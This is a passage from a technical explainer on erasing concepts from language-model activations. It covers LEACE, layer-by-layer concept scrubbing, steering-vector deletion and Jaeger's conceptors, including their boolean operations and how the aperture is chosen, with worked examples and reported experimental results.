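Deleting the best predictor's direction changes the activations less than LEACE does, but it leaves the class means different. Oracle LEACE, the last edit in the table, changes the activations even less and does equalize the means, but it requires each example's label. EleutherAI warns that using the label can backfire, because the edit can leave nonlinear traces of it. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the label, since it uses only the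 activation.

### Removing gender from BERT

In the first of their 2023 experiments, Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's last-layer activations on the biographies, then trained new logistic regression probes to recover it. They compared LEACE with INLP and RLACE at ranks from 1 to 100. Only LEACE reduced gender accuracy to chance with a small edit, though RLACE came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster, because it computes the edit directly instead of searching for it.

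They then looked at the effect on predicting professions:

| | Profession accuracy (%) | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3 | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, same classifier | 77.3 | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, retrained classifier | 78.1 | 0.158 |

With the classifier unchanged, LEACE more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by two points. The correlation between the gap in each profession and the share of women in it fell from 0.867 before the edit to 0.392 afterwards.

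Retraining the classifier undid most of the improvement in the gap. This is consistent with the theorem, because the gap compares men and women in the same profession, while LEACE equalizes their mean activations only across all professions together. A retrained classifier can pick up the differences that remain between men and women within a profession, such as surgery or nursing.

A second experiment repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 coarse parts of speech, editing one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left part of speech more predictable than by always guessing the most common one. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech. INLP harmed word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. The LEACE result is more believable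 because INLP deleted nearly half of the dimensions.

### Concept scrubbing

Because later layers can rebuild a deleted concept, concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer. Fitting all the edits on the unmodified model would not work reliably, because each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore go through the layers in order:

1. Collect the activations at the first layer and fit LEACE to them.
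2. Apply the edit and run the edited activations through the layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit to the activations that come out, and continue to the last layer.

They used this to test how much language models rely on part of speech, using four sizes of EleutherAI's Pythia and three of Meta's LLaMA. For each family, they fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens of text resembling its training data and measured the loss on another 4.2 million. An automatic tagger labeled the parts of speech.

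Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with the usual random control, applied at every layer, and with spectral attribute removal (SAL), from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022). SAL uses a singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix to rank directions by how strongly they covary with the labels, then orthogonally projects out the top ones. Belrose and colleagues removed all the directions with nonzero covariance, so SAL also met the guardedness condition. For two classes, this version of SAL is the same as mean projection.

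The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last row gives the loss of a baseline that predicts each token from its overall frequency alone.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
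| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random deletion barely changed the loss, while removing part of speech at least doubled it in every model. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They add that using SAL alone would have overstated this reliance, because SAL raised the loss more than LEACE did in all seven models.

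The same caution applies to LEACE, whose loss was worse than the frequency baseline's in three of the four Pythia models. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use the preceding words, so the edit probably damaged these models more generally. The random control is also weaker than it looks, because it matches the number of deleted directions but not the size of the edit, and a few random directions out of thousands usually carry little variance. SAL differs from LEACE both in ignoring correlations between features and in lacking an offset for the mean, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

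Oblique projections can also be unstable because, unlike orthogonal projections, they can lengthen vectors. In the worked example, LEACE moves (0, 2) to (1, 2), which is longer. In early scrubbing experiments, activations at certain layers of some models grew until the output was no longer a valid number. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the SAL matrix whenever they calculated that the total variance would increase. Both matrices send Σxz to zero, so any mixture of them does too.

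Belrose and colleagues called for tests on much narrower concepts than part of speech. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, ran one on a small transformer they trained to translate English into Japanese. In the training data, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "broke a cup on the table". They tested the model on sentences in which such a phrase modified the subject. The full model translated none of these correctly, but with only a subset of its weights it translated 57 percent correctly.

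Scrubbing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced that accuracy almost to zero. Scrubbing only the information about phrases that modify direct objects raised it, and the effect was larger in a second task, converting sentences into logical formulas. This is the kind of specific change in behavior that a narrow erasure should produce, and Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subset had overfitted to direct objects.

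Kumon and Yanaka measured side effects by checking whether a probe could translate each content word on its own, which requires no grammar. After they removed phrase boundaries, the share of sentences with every content word correct fell from 90.1 to 88.8 percent in the full model, but from 88.0 to 81.2 percent in the subset. They also tested the erasure itself with a linear probe, which in nearly all cases labeled no sentence entirely correctly. This test is lenient because a single wrong word makes the whole sentence count as a failure.

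LEACE removes only the differences between class means, so a nonlinear probe may still detect the concept from other differences, such as those in the spread of each class. *MANCE* (2026) therefore uses LEACE as a first step, before procedures that target the remaining differences.

### When deleting a steering vector is LEACE

Activation steering controls a model's output by changing its activations as it generates text. The steering vector s is usually the difference between the mean activation with a concept and without it. Deleting the component along s, which replaces each activation x with x − s(s·x), suppresses the concept. Practitioners had treated this edit as a rule of thumb. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is the same as LEACE if the activations have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix.

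If the covariance matrix is the identity, whitening changes nothing, so W can be removed from the formula. If the mean is also zero, so can the offset. The formula then reduces to the orthogonal projection along the cross-covariance, which for two classes points in the direction of s.

The vector must also have length 1. In the worked example, the raw difference is (2, 0), and using it without rescaling would turn x₁ into x₁ − 4x₁ = −3x₁, which reverses the sign of the concept component and triples its size.

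If the mean is not zero, the deletion still equalizes the class means, because adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the covariance. But it sets the component along s to zero rather than to its average. If the overall mean in the worked example were (5, 0), plain deletion would produce a mean squared change of 2 + 25 = 27 instead of 2, and the later layers would receive values near 0 where they normally receive values near 5. Measuring the component from the mean avoids this problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does this when it projects activations onto the line between the class means, which passes through the overall mean but generally not through the origin.

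When variances are unequal or dimensions are correlated, orthogonal deletion changes the activations more than necessary, unless δ is a principal direction of the data, as in the untilted biography picture. In that case, it coincides with LEACE. In the worked example, the mean squared change is 2 for deletion and 1.5 for LEACE, but the difference can be much larger. If the variances along two principal directions are 100 and 1 and δ lies halfway between them, the mean squared change is 50.5 for orthogonal deletion and about 2 for LEACE. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* illustrates the underlying problem with two classes that overlap considerably along δ, although another linear classifier separates them fairly well. The component along δ then consists mostly of variation unrelated to the concept, and orthogonal deletion removes all of it.

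Real activations are not standardized. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) measured the variance of each activation coordinate in language models with one, two and four layers and found large differences, which whitening mostly evened out. These models are tiny, but the full formula takes so little compute that there is little reason to assume standardized activations in larger ones. For Qwen2.5 14B, Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the covariance matrices from 50,000 samples in under half an hour. This is done once per model, and each new concept takes about another minute. The edit can be folded into the model's weights, so it doesn't slow down generation. Gaintseva and colleagues also multiply the deleted part by a strength β, as in partial LEACE, and setting β to 2 reverses the concept.

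The equivalence does not extend to the more common form of steering, which adds the same multiple of s to every activation. This shift moves both class means equally, so the covariance with the label stays the same and a newly trained probe predicts the concept as well as before. The shift can still change the model's behavior. In another post, EleutherAI proves that the weights of any linear predictor that beats a constant must have a positive dot product with δ. Subtracting a multiple of δ therefore lowers the score of every such predictor, including any the model may use.

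## Conceptors: suppressing directions by degrees

LEACE and the projections before it remove a chosen component completely, whereas a conceptor scales each direction by its own gain between 0 and 1, depending on how much the activations vary along it. Conceptors come from work on recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in at every step. In *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, Jaeger (2014) stored four signals in one such network of 100 neurons and sought to recall them one at a time. Each signal drives the activations into a differently shaped cloud of points, so confining the network to one cloud should make it reproduce the matching signal.

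Jaeger wanted a matrix that keeps the main directions of a cloud of activations and fades out the minor ones, with a single number to adjust how many count as main. For a sine wave, projecting onto all the directions the cloud occupies would have changed nothing, because the activations spread at least slightly into all 100 dimensions. Keeping only the top few principal components would have required an arbitrary cutoff.

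### Deriving the gains

A conceptor is the matrix C that minimizes

E‖x − Cx‖² + λ‖C‖²,

where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C and λ = α⁻². The first term is smallest when C leaves the activations unchanged, and the second when C is zero. Jaeger calls α the aperture, by analogy with a camera. Raising α has the same effect as scaling up all the activations, much as a wider lens opening lets in more light.

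The first term equals tr((I − C)R(I − C)ᵀ), where R is the second-moment matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The derivative of the whole expression with respect to C is 2C(R + λI) − 2R, and setting it to zero gives

C = R(R + λI)⁻¹.

Because λ is positive, the expression curves upward in every direction, so this is its only minimum. C has the same eigenvectors as R, so we can also work out each gain separately. Along an eigenvector with variance r, a gain of g adds (1 − g)²r to the error and λg² to the penalty. The total is smallest at g = r/(r + λ).

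Suppression uses I − C, whose gain along the same direction is

1 − r/(r + λ) = λ/(r + λ) = 1/(1 + α²r).

The table shows how much of each component remains for three directions with variances of 9, 1 and 0.1.

| Variance | I − C, α = 0.1 | I − C, α = 1 | I − C, α = 10 | Deleting the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 92% | 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 1% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 91% | 9% | 100% |

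At α = 1, the average squared change is about 7.5 for I − C and 9 for deleting the top direction. The graded edit is smaller overall, but it affects all three directions and changes their order by variance. The remaining variances are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.08, so the middle direction now varies most. In general, a direction with original variance r has remaining variance r/(1 + α²r)², which peaks at λ/4 when r = λ. When r is above λ, a larger original variance leaves a smaller remaining variance.

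I − C approaches the identity as α approaches 0, leaving activations almost unchanged. As α grows, it approaches a hard projection that deletes every direction in which the fitting activations vary at all, even if the variation is only noise. No aperture makes I − C delete exactly the top k principal components and leave the rest unchanged, but it comes close if λ falls in a wide gap between the k-th largest variance and the next.

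At a large aperture, a conceptor can act almost like a hard projection. In their May 2026 steering experiments, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted each conceptor on 200 sentences, which allows at most 200 nonzero gains. At α = 10, the gains in two Gemma models summed to between 196 and 199, averaged over layers. The complement of such a conceptor would delete nearly everything in the span of the fitting sentences' activations.

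*A conceptor by any other name* points out that the formula is much older than the name. C is the ridge regression solution (least squares with a penalty on large weights) for predicting the activations from themselves. It is also the Wiener filter, which engineers used in the 1940s to clean up radar signals. Suppose an activation x is the sum of a concept part with second-moment matrix R and unrelated noise with variance λ in every direction. The best linear estimate of the concept part is Cx, and (I − C)x is what remains after subtracting that estimate.

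This gives a condition under which I − C is the right operator for removal, but language models don't meet it, because the "noise" is everything else the model represents and its variance differs greatly between directions. The post suggests whitening in such cases, which amounts to replacing λI with the covariance matrix N of everything else, so the filter becomes R(R + N)⁻¹.

### NOT, OR, AND and AND-NOT

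Jaeger defines logical operations on conceptors in terms of the data used to compute them. Let C be the conceptor computed from a matrix R, and B the conceptor computed from a matrix Q, both with λ = 1.

- NOT C is I − C. It is the conceptor that data with the inverse matrix R⁻¹ would give, so a variance of 9 becomes 1/9.
- C OR B adds the two matrices, giving (R + Q)(R + Q + I)⁻¹.
- C AND B adds their inverses instead. In terms of the conceptors, the result is (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹.
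- C AND NOT B applies AND to C and I − B.

The table lists each operator's gain along three directions. Texts about concept C have a variance of 9 along the first two, and texts about concept B have a variance of 4 along the first and third.

| Operator | Shared direction | Only C varies | Only B varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| NOT C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
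| C OR B | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C AND B | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| C AND NOT B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 |

Applying the complement of an operator C, I − C, removes what C describes. The complement of C OR B suppresses both concepts and leaves 7 percent of the shared direction, whereas applying I − C and then I − B would leave only 2 percent. Jaeger used the same complement to find free memory. If C is the OR of all the signals stored so far, I − C marks the directions still available for new ones.

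The complement of C AND NOT B suppresses the concept captured by C while protecting the one captured by B, such as suppressing gender while protecting occupation. It leaves 10 percent of the direction that only C uses and 80 percent of the direction that C and B share, so most of the gender information in the shared direction remains.

Concepts often share directions. In their November 2026 paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared the 20 leading conceptor directions for sentiment, political leaning and expressions of depression in five models. Deleting the sentiment directions would remove 22 to 33 percent of the squared length of the depression directions, and vice versa. The loss would be 4 to 18 percent when political leaning is paired with either of the other two concepts.

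Conceptors follow only some of the rules of ordinary logic. The order of the operands doesn't matter and a double NOT cancels out, but AND does not distribute over OR, and C OR C gives C with its aperture multiplied by √2. A researcher who uses OR to merge the conceptors for five similar gender word lists therefore multiplies the aperture by about √5, unless they rescale the result.

AND has a stricter limitation, since Jaeger proves that its result contains only directions that lie exactly in the range of both conceptors. Two conceptors fitted on 200 sentences each, in a model with 2,304 dimensions, will usually share no such direction. Their AND is then zero, and any nonzero result depends on the software's numerical tolerance. AND-NOT avoids this problem because I − B has a nonzero gain in every direction.

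Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested both operations on Gemma-2-2B, using them to strengthen concepts rather than remove them. For each pair of concepts, they used 300 questions with four possible answers: one matching both concepts, one matching only the first, one matching only the second, and one neutral. For abortion and LGBTQ rights, AND-NOT raised the probability of the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only answer from 0.31 to 0.22.

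They conclude that AND works better when the concepts overlap, but the evidence is weak. For this pair, whose overlap is about 0.50, AND raised the probability of the answer matching both concepts by 0.05. For political leaning and sentiment, whose overlap is only about 0.19, AND raised that probability by 0.06, although the model did not choose the matching answer more often.

### High variance is not the same as the concept

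Suppressing whatever varied in the fitting data is appropriate when the unwanted part is the dominant variation. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018), an early use of NOT for removal, applied the operation to word vectors without labels.

When a conceptor targets a specific concept, the result depends heavily on the texts used to fit it. For example, *Correcting the Common Discourse Bias in Linear Representation of Sentences using Conceptors* (2018) reports that, for sentence vectors, conceptors fitted on individual word vectors usually worked better than those fitted on averages over sentences. Adding a fixed list of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") improved the results further.

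Sentences that differ in sentiment also differ in topic and wording. To separate these, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote positive, negative and neutral sentences about the same 24 topics. They left out one topic, took the 20 leading directions from either the opinionated or the neutral sentences on the others, and measured how much of the difference between positive and negative activations on the omitted topic those directions covered. In Gemma-2-2B, directions from the opinionated sentences covered 36 percent, while those from the two neutral sets covered 10 and 12 percent. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the figures were 38 percent for the opinionated sentences and 19 and 23 percent for the neutral sets.

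The directions therefore contain sentiment information beyond the topic. But in Qwen, sentences without sentiment produced at least half as much coverage as the opinionated ones. On a new topic, even the 20 leading directions from the opinionated sentences missed most of the contrast, so suppressing them would leave most of it in place.

OLMo 3 7B is a more extreme case. The ten leading directions of one sentiment conceptor covered only 3.7 percent of the squared length of the contrast on new topics, while the single line between the class means covered 19 percent. The ten directions had gains above 0.99, so suppressing them would delete ten dimensions almost completely but remove little of the sentiment contrast. Even the complement of the full conceptor would leave 74 percent of the contrast. These results are for activations averaged over tokens. With activations from the last token, the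 ten directions did better than the single line.

### Centering and the choice of fitting examples

Without centering, R contains an extra term, μμᵀ, for the common mean. Suppose that one coordinate is always close to 10, with a variance of only 0.1. Its second moment is 100.1, and at α = 1 the complement I − C reduces the 10 to about 0.1, although this coordinate hardly distinguishes one text from another. If one subtracts the mean before fitting, r is only 0.1. The centered edit

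x′ = μ + (I − C)(x − μ) = x − C(x − μ)

then leaves the 10 in place and shrinks deviations from it by 9 percent.

Jaeger did not center his conceptors, and neither did Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues in the May 2026 experiments. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, found that centering made little difference when they used conceptors to make GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, perform simple tasks on words. Centering changed accuracy most on naming a country's capital, raising it from 81.6 to 85.3 percent.

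This is weak evidence about removal, because Postmus and Abreu multiplied the activations by C. A large mean has a gain close to 1 under C, so it remains with or without centering. Multiplying by I − C would make it one of the most strongly suppressed components.

The choice of which mean to subtract also matters. Subtracting the overall mean when fitting a conceptor on positive and negative texts together preserves the gap between the two classes. If the fit uses only positive texts, subtracting their mean removes that gap, so the conceptor captures only how positive texts differ from one another.

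Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured this on reviews from three websites, leaving one website out of each fit. In Gemma-2-2B, the 20 leading directions covered 76 percent of the sentiment contrast on the omitted website when fitted to both positive and negative reviews. When fitted to only positive or only negative reviews, with each set centered on its own mean, they covered 52 and 48 percent. These figures rose to 78 and 80 percent when all the fits subtracted the same center, midway between the classes. Much of the benefit of using both classes therefore came from keeping the gap between their means.

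Skipping centering is not a substitute for using a shared center. In the uncentered May 2026 experiments, ten directions from a single class captured only about 10 percent of the sentiment gap in the Gemma models, compared with at least 95 percent for both classes together. The common mean probably dominated the one-class fits, so they barely captured each class's much smaller offset.

The comparison texts also affect how many directions a concept appears to need. In Llama 3.1 8B, when sentences expressing symptoms of depression were paired with explicit denials of those symptoms, the line between the two class means captured 80 percent of the contrast on new sentences. When the comparison sentences described flourishing instead, that line captured only 23 percent, and ten conceptor directions captured 67 percent. "Depression" is close to a single direction when contrasted with denials, but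 contrasting it with flourishing brings in much of what distinguishes a miserable life from a happy one.

### Splitting a conceptor into three parts

The November 2026 paper gives an exact account of what a conceptor contains when one fits it on two classes and subtracts the overall mean. Let R₊ and R₋ be the covariance matrices of the classes around their own means, p and q the shares of the classes, and R_w = pR₊ + qR₋ the average within-class covariance. With δ as the difference between the class means, the pooled covariance is again R_w + pqδδᵀ, and the conceptor is the sum of three matrices:

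C = C̄ + D + J.

The first, C̄, is the average pole filter ("pole" means class). It is the weighted average of two conceptors, each fitted on one class around that class's mean, so it contains no information about the gap between the classes.

The second, D, is the mean separation, which adds the effect of that gap. Since C = I − λ(R + λI)⁻¹, the question is how the inverse changes when one adds pqδδᵀ to R_w. A standard identity for such changes, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives

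D = k(A⁻¹δ)(A⁻¹δ)ᵀ, with A = R_w + λI and k = λpq/(1 + pq·δᵀA⁻¹δ).

D acts along the single direction A⁻¹δ, which gives less weight to noisy directions. A linear predictor with a penalty on large weights has this same direction, so A⁻¹δ is more like the direction INLP deletes than like δ, which mean projection deletes.

The third matrix, J, called the covariance shape, is the difference between the conceptor of the average covariance and the average of the two conceptors. It is zero only if both classes have the same covariance matrix. A conceptor can therefore depend on differences in spread that do not affect LEACE.

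In the untilted biography picture with λ = 2, I − C moved the biography at (4, 1) to (0.8, 0.5). The decomposition shows where this suppression came from. On the gender axis, the within-class variance is 1, so the average pole filter contributes 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. The mean separation contributes another 1/6, for a total gain of 1/2. On the occupation axis, the average pole filter contributes 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8 and the other two parts contribute nothing. The difference between women and men therefore accounts for only a third of the suppression on the gender axis and none of it on the occupation axis.

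The covariance shape is zero in this picture because both groups have the same spread. If the variance on the gender axis were 0.5 for women and 1.5 for men, the covariance shape would contribute 0.02, and the average pole filter would fall to 0.31.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested how well each combination of the three parts preserves the contrast δ between classes in a group of texts left out of the fit. Their error measure, ‖Cδ − δ‖²/‖δ‖², is also the share of the contrast's squared length that remains after multiplying by I − C, so their results also show how much of the contrast I − C removes. The table gives the remaining share in Llama 3.1 8B, with λ set to the average variance per dimension.

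| Part of C used | Sentiment (%) | Political stance (%) | Depression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pole filter only | 16.9 | 24.5 | 19.1 |
| With mean separation | 10.8 | 24.2 | 14.8 |
| With covariance shape | 14.4 | 21.9 | 14.8 |
| Full conceptor | 9.3 | 21.7 | 11.4 |

The average pole filter alone removes 83 percent of the sentiment contrast, although it does not use the gap between the class means. Much of the contrast evidently lies along directions in which activations also vary a lot within each class, so suppressing high-variance directions in general reduces it too. For political stance, adding the mean separation makes almost no difference.

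The full conceptor removed the most in all five models. It left 4 to 17 percent of the squared length for sentiment, 15 to 27 percent for political stance and 6 to 48 percent for depression. Squared lengths make the removal look more thorough than it is, because 9.3 percent of the squared length is about 30 percent of the length.

Some of the full conceptor's advantage comes from its greater strength, because D and J can only increase the gains. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues rescaled all the operators to the same total gain, the full conceptor had the lower error in only 137 of 270 comparisons, about what chance would give.

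They also trained classifiers to tell the two classes apart in new groups of texts. Classifiers using only the one direction in D did better than those using the conceptor's 20 leading directions in 25 of 30 tests, and tied in two. So the information that best separates the classes can be concentrated in a part of the conceptor that accounts for little of its suppression.

### Applying the operator in a transformer

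The most direct method, full replacement, replaces the activation x at a chosen layer with (I − C)x. Steering experiments use C instead of I − C, usually replacing x with βCx, where β sets the strength. A factor like β would be undesirable in removal because it would also rescale directions unrelated to the concept.

Interpolation mixes the edited activation with the original:

(1 − β)x + β(I − C)x = x − βCx.

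No gain can then fall below 1 − β. With α = 1 and β = ½, the directions with variances of 9, 1 and 0.1 keep 55, 75 and 95 percent of their components. With full replacement and a smaller aperture, α = ⅓, they keep 50, 90 and 99 percent. The two settings shrink the highest-variance direction by about the same amount, but the smaller aperture preserves more of the other two.

In the May 2026 steering experiments, replacement produced degenerate output in 38 percent of configurations and interpolation in 13 percent. These rates may not apply to removal, because multiplying by C suppresses the low-variance directions that multiplying by I − C preserves. For removal, the centered version of interpolation is x − βC(x − μ). The November experiments steered text generation with a similar blend, but used it to amplify concepts.

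The third option is to merge the operator into the model's weights. If the next step multiplies the activation x by a matrix W, storing W(I − C) in place of W gives the same result as editing x first. Centering only adds a constant vector, WCμ. Postmus and Abreu propose merging C into the query, key and value matrices, which the attention mechanism uses to decide what information to copy between tokens. This eliminates the extra computation during generation.

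Merging the edit into these three matrices changes only what one attention step reads, while the unedited activation continues to the rest of the model. Many transformers also normalize activations before the attention step, so in those models the merged edit acts on the normalized values. Removing a concept from everything downstream requires editing the shared channel between layers or changing every matrix that reads from it.

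Stored as a separate matrix, a conceptor takes 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision for activations with 4,096 dimensions, and 268 megabytes for 8,192 dimensions. Fitting takes only about 30 seconds per concept for Gemma-2-9B. LEACE for two classes needs only three vectors (the class difference, the predictor's weights and the mean). A conceptor fitted on a few hundred sentences can also be stored compactly, because it has no more nonzero gains than fitting examples.

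The remaining choice is which tokens to edit. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found little difference between steering all tokens and steering only the last one. The choice matters more for removal, because later layers can copy the concept back from unedited tokens.

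## Choosing the aperture

Along a direction with variance r, the gain of I − C is 1/(1 + α²r). I − C therefore removes more than half of the component along that direction when r is above α⁻², which is a standard deviation of 1/α, and less than half when r is below it. An aperture of 0.1 halves the component along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, and an aperture of 10 halves it along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1.

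### The same aperture means different things in different models

Suppose a direction has variance r = 4 and the aperture α is 0.5. Then α²r = 1, and I − C leaves half of the component. If a researcher doubles every activation, the variance rises to 16 and the same aperture leaves 20 percent. Setting α to 0.25 brings this back to half. In general, multiplying all activations by c multiplies every variance by c², so dividing α by c keeps the edit the same.

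Activation size varies between models and between layers of the same model. Each layer adds its result to the running total, so activations usually grow with depth, and a fixed aperture then suppresses more at later layers. The effect of an aperture also depends on how the activations were collected. Averaging over the tokens of a sentence usually cancels some of the variation, and skipping centering adds the mean to the second moments. The strength of a published aperture is therefore hard to judge unless the paper also reports the variances.

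Aperture settings differ widely across work on language models. The first two rows of the table come from Joris Postmus's bachelor's thesis, which preceded his paper with Abreu.

| Source | Use | α | Variance that I − C would halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postmus, thesis, uncentered | steering GPT-J | 0.0125 | 6,400 |
| Postmus, thesis, centered | steering GPT-J | 0.05 | 400 |
| Postmus and Abreu, 2024 paper | steering, general recommendation | 0.1 | 100 |
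| Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, May 2026 | measuring quota | 10 | 0.01 |
| Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, November 2026 | preserving contrasts | varies | average variance per dimension |

The thresholds for α = 0.1 and α = 10 differ by a factor of 10,000. The two settings would produce the same edit only if activations in the model using α = 0.1 were a hundred times larger than in the model using α = 10.

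The two rows from the thesis are a better test because they come from the same model and the same task, turning a word into its antonym. Subtracting the mean raised the best aperture from 0.0125 to 0.05, which lowers the threshold by a factor of 16. We would expect a lower threshold if the mean had inflated the second moments. However, the search had a final precision of only 0.0125, so the exact factor is unreliable.

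The recommendation of 0.1 is also less firm than it looks. Postmus and Abreu report that this aperture performed within 10 percent of the best one in every experiment, but their appendix lists 0.05 as the best for GPT-J on all tasks. For GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, it lists 0.0125 for naming capitals, 0.1 for translating English into French, and 0.05 for the other tasks. They tried only four apertures, and 0.1 was the largest, so a larger one might have done better on the translation task.

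None of these steering values carries over to removal, even in the same model. Steering multiplies activations by βC, and the best β for GPT-J was 2. With α = 0.05, this scales a direction of variance r by 2r/(r + 400), which amplifies directions with a variance above 400 and shrinks the rest. That setting worked because the model could do without much of its low-variance activity. Removal with I − C takes away high-variance activity instead, and the steering results don't show how much of that the model can lose.

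### Setting λ from the data

In their November experiments on preserving contrasts, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues avoided the problem of scale by setting λ to tr(R)/d, the average variance over the d dimensions. If activations double in size, this λ quadruples along with the variances, so the gains stay the same. A direction with a share s of the total variance has a gain of 1/(1 + sd) under I − C.

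This setting is strong when there are few fitting texts, even though it only halves the component along a direction of average variance. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and the depression conceptors used at most 182 sentences, so the variance is zero in nearly all of the directions being averaged. If the nonzero variances were all equal, each would be about 23 times the average, and I − C would leave 4 percent of the component. It would leave 2.4 percent along a direction with 1 percent of the total variance. Averaging over only the directions in which the fitting activations vary would give a weaker edit that depends less on the number of sentences.

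Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also tried values of λ ten times larger and ten times smaller. The table shows the percentage of the contrast's squared length that I − C would leave in texts not used in the fit, with strength increasing from left to right.

| Model and concept | λ = 10 × average | λ = average | λ = 0.1 × average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment | 19.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
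| Llama 3.1 8B, political stance | 34.7 | 21.7 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, depression | 15.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B, sentiment | 24.7 | 16.5 | 14.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B, political stance | 38.9 | 27.1 | 25.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, depression | 51.0 | 48.0 | 47.9 |

The aperture grows tenfold from the first column to the last. This removes most of the remaining sentiment contrast in Llama but makes almost no difference for depression in OLMo. A conceptor has no effect on directions in which the fitting activations never varied, and close to half of the depression contrast in OLMo evidently lies in such directions, so no aperture can remove that part. Depression was the least sensitive to aperture of the three concepts in all five models, and it also had the fewest fitting sentences.

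Once the remaining contrast stops falling, a larger aperture can only do more damage, because it further suppresses the weaker directions of the fitting texts, including those that reflect topic and wording. At that point, it is better to fit on more varied texts.

### How sharply one aperture can separate directions

Cutting the top direction to 5 percent requires α²r = 19. A direction with a tenth of the variance then has α²r = 1.9, so it falls to about 34 percent, even though removing it was not the goal. The table gives results for other directions and targets.

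| Variance relative to the top direction | Top cut to 50% | Top cut to 20% | Top cut to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 1/10 | 91% | 71% | 34% |
| 1/100 | 99% | 96% | 84% |
| 1/1,000 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% |

The gain of I − C, plotted against the logarithm of the variance, is an S-shaped curve. Changing the aperture shifts the curve left or right without making it steeper, so to leave 10 percent of one direction and 90 percent of another, the first must have 81 times the variance of the second. For 5 and 95 percent, the ratio is 361.

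If variances decline gradually across directions, graded removal that strongly suppresses the top direction also partly suppresses many directions below it. Hard removal of the top direction doesn't suppress the others.

### Jaeger's rule

In a 2014 report, Jaeger proposes a way to choose the aperture α without testing behavior. The method is to pick the α at which the squared Frobenius norm of C, which is the sum of the squared gains, rises fastest with log α.

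For one direction with gain g, the derivative of g with respect to log α is 2g(1 − g). The derivative of g² is therefore 4g²(1 − g), which is largest at g = 2/3. This gives α = √(2/r), and the complement leaves a third of the component. Multiplying the activations by c shifts the whole curve along the log α axis and moves its steepest point from α to α/c, so the rule handles changes of scale correctly.

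This makes some sense for storing patterns. A very small aperture keeps almost nothing of a pattern, and a very large one lets through every direction in which the activations vary. A useful setting should therefore lie between the two, where the conceptor changes quickly with the aperture.

For removal, the same reasoning applies to the operator I − C, whose squared norm falls fastest when its gain is 2/3, which means g = 1/3. The aperture is then half as large, and the edit leaves two thirds of the component rather than one third. The rule doesn't determine which version to use. Using the gains instead of their squares gives g = 1/2 in both versions, but that choice is no better justified.

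Real activations have many directions, which causes a more serious problem. Suppose the concept lies along one direction with a variance of 9, and the fitting texts also vary along a hundred other directions with a variance of 0.1 each. The hundred directions dominate the sum, so Jaeger's rule gives an aperture of about 4.5, which gives each of them a gain of 2/3. The complement therefore leaves 0.6 percent of the concept direction but only a third of each of the others. An aperture of 1.5 would cut the concept direction to 5 percent and leave 82 percent of each of the others.

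The rule depends only on the variances, so it cannot account for which directions carry the concept or which ones the model needs. It may still help find the range of apertures in which the gains change, before a search that measures both.

### Setting a target quota

Another option is to choose the quota, or average gain, in advance and search for the α that gives the conceptor this quota. The search is simple because the quota always rises with α. Like Jaeger's rule, this method adapts to the scale of the activations.

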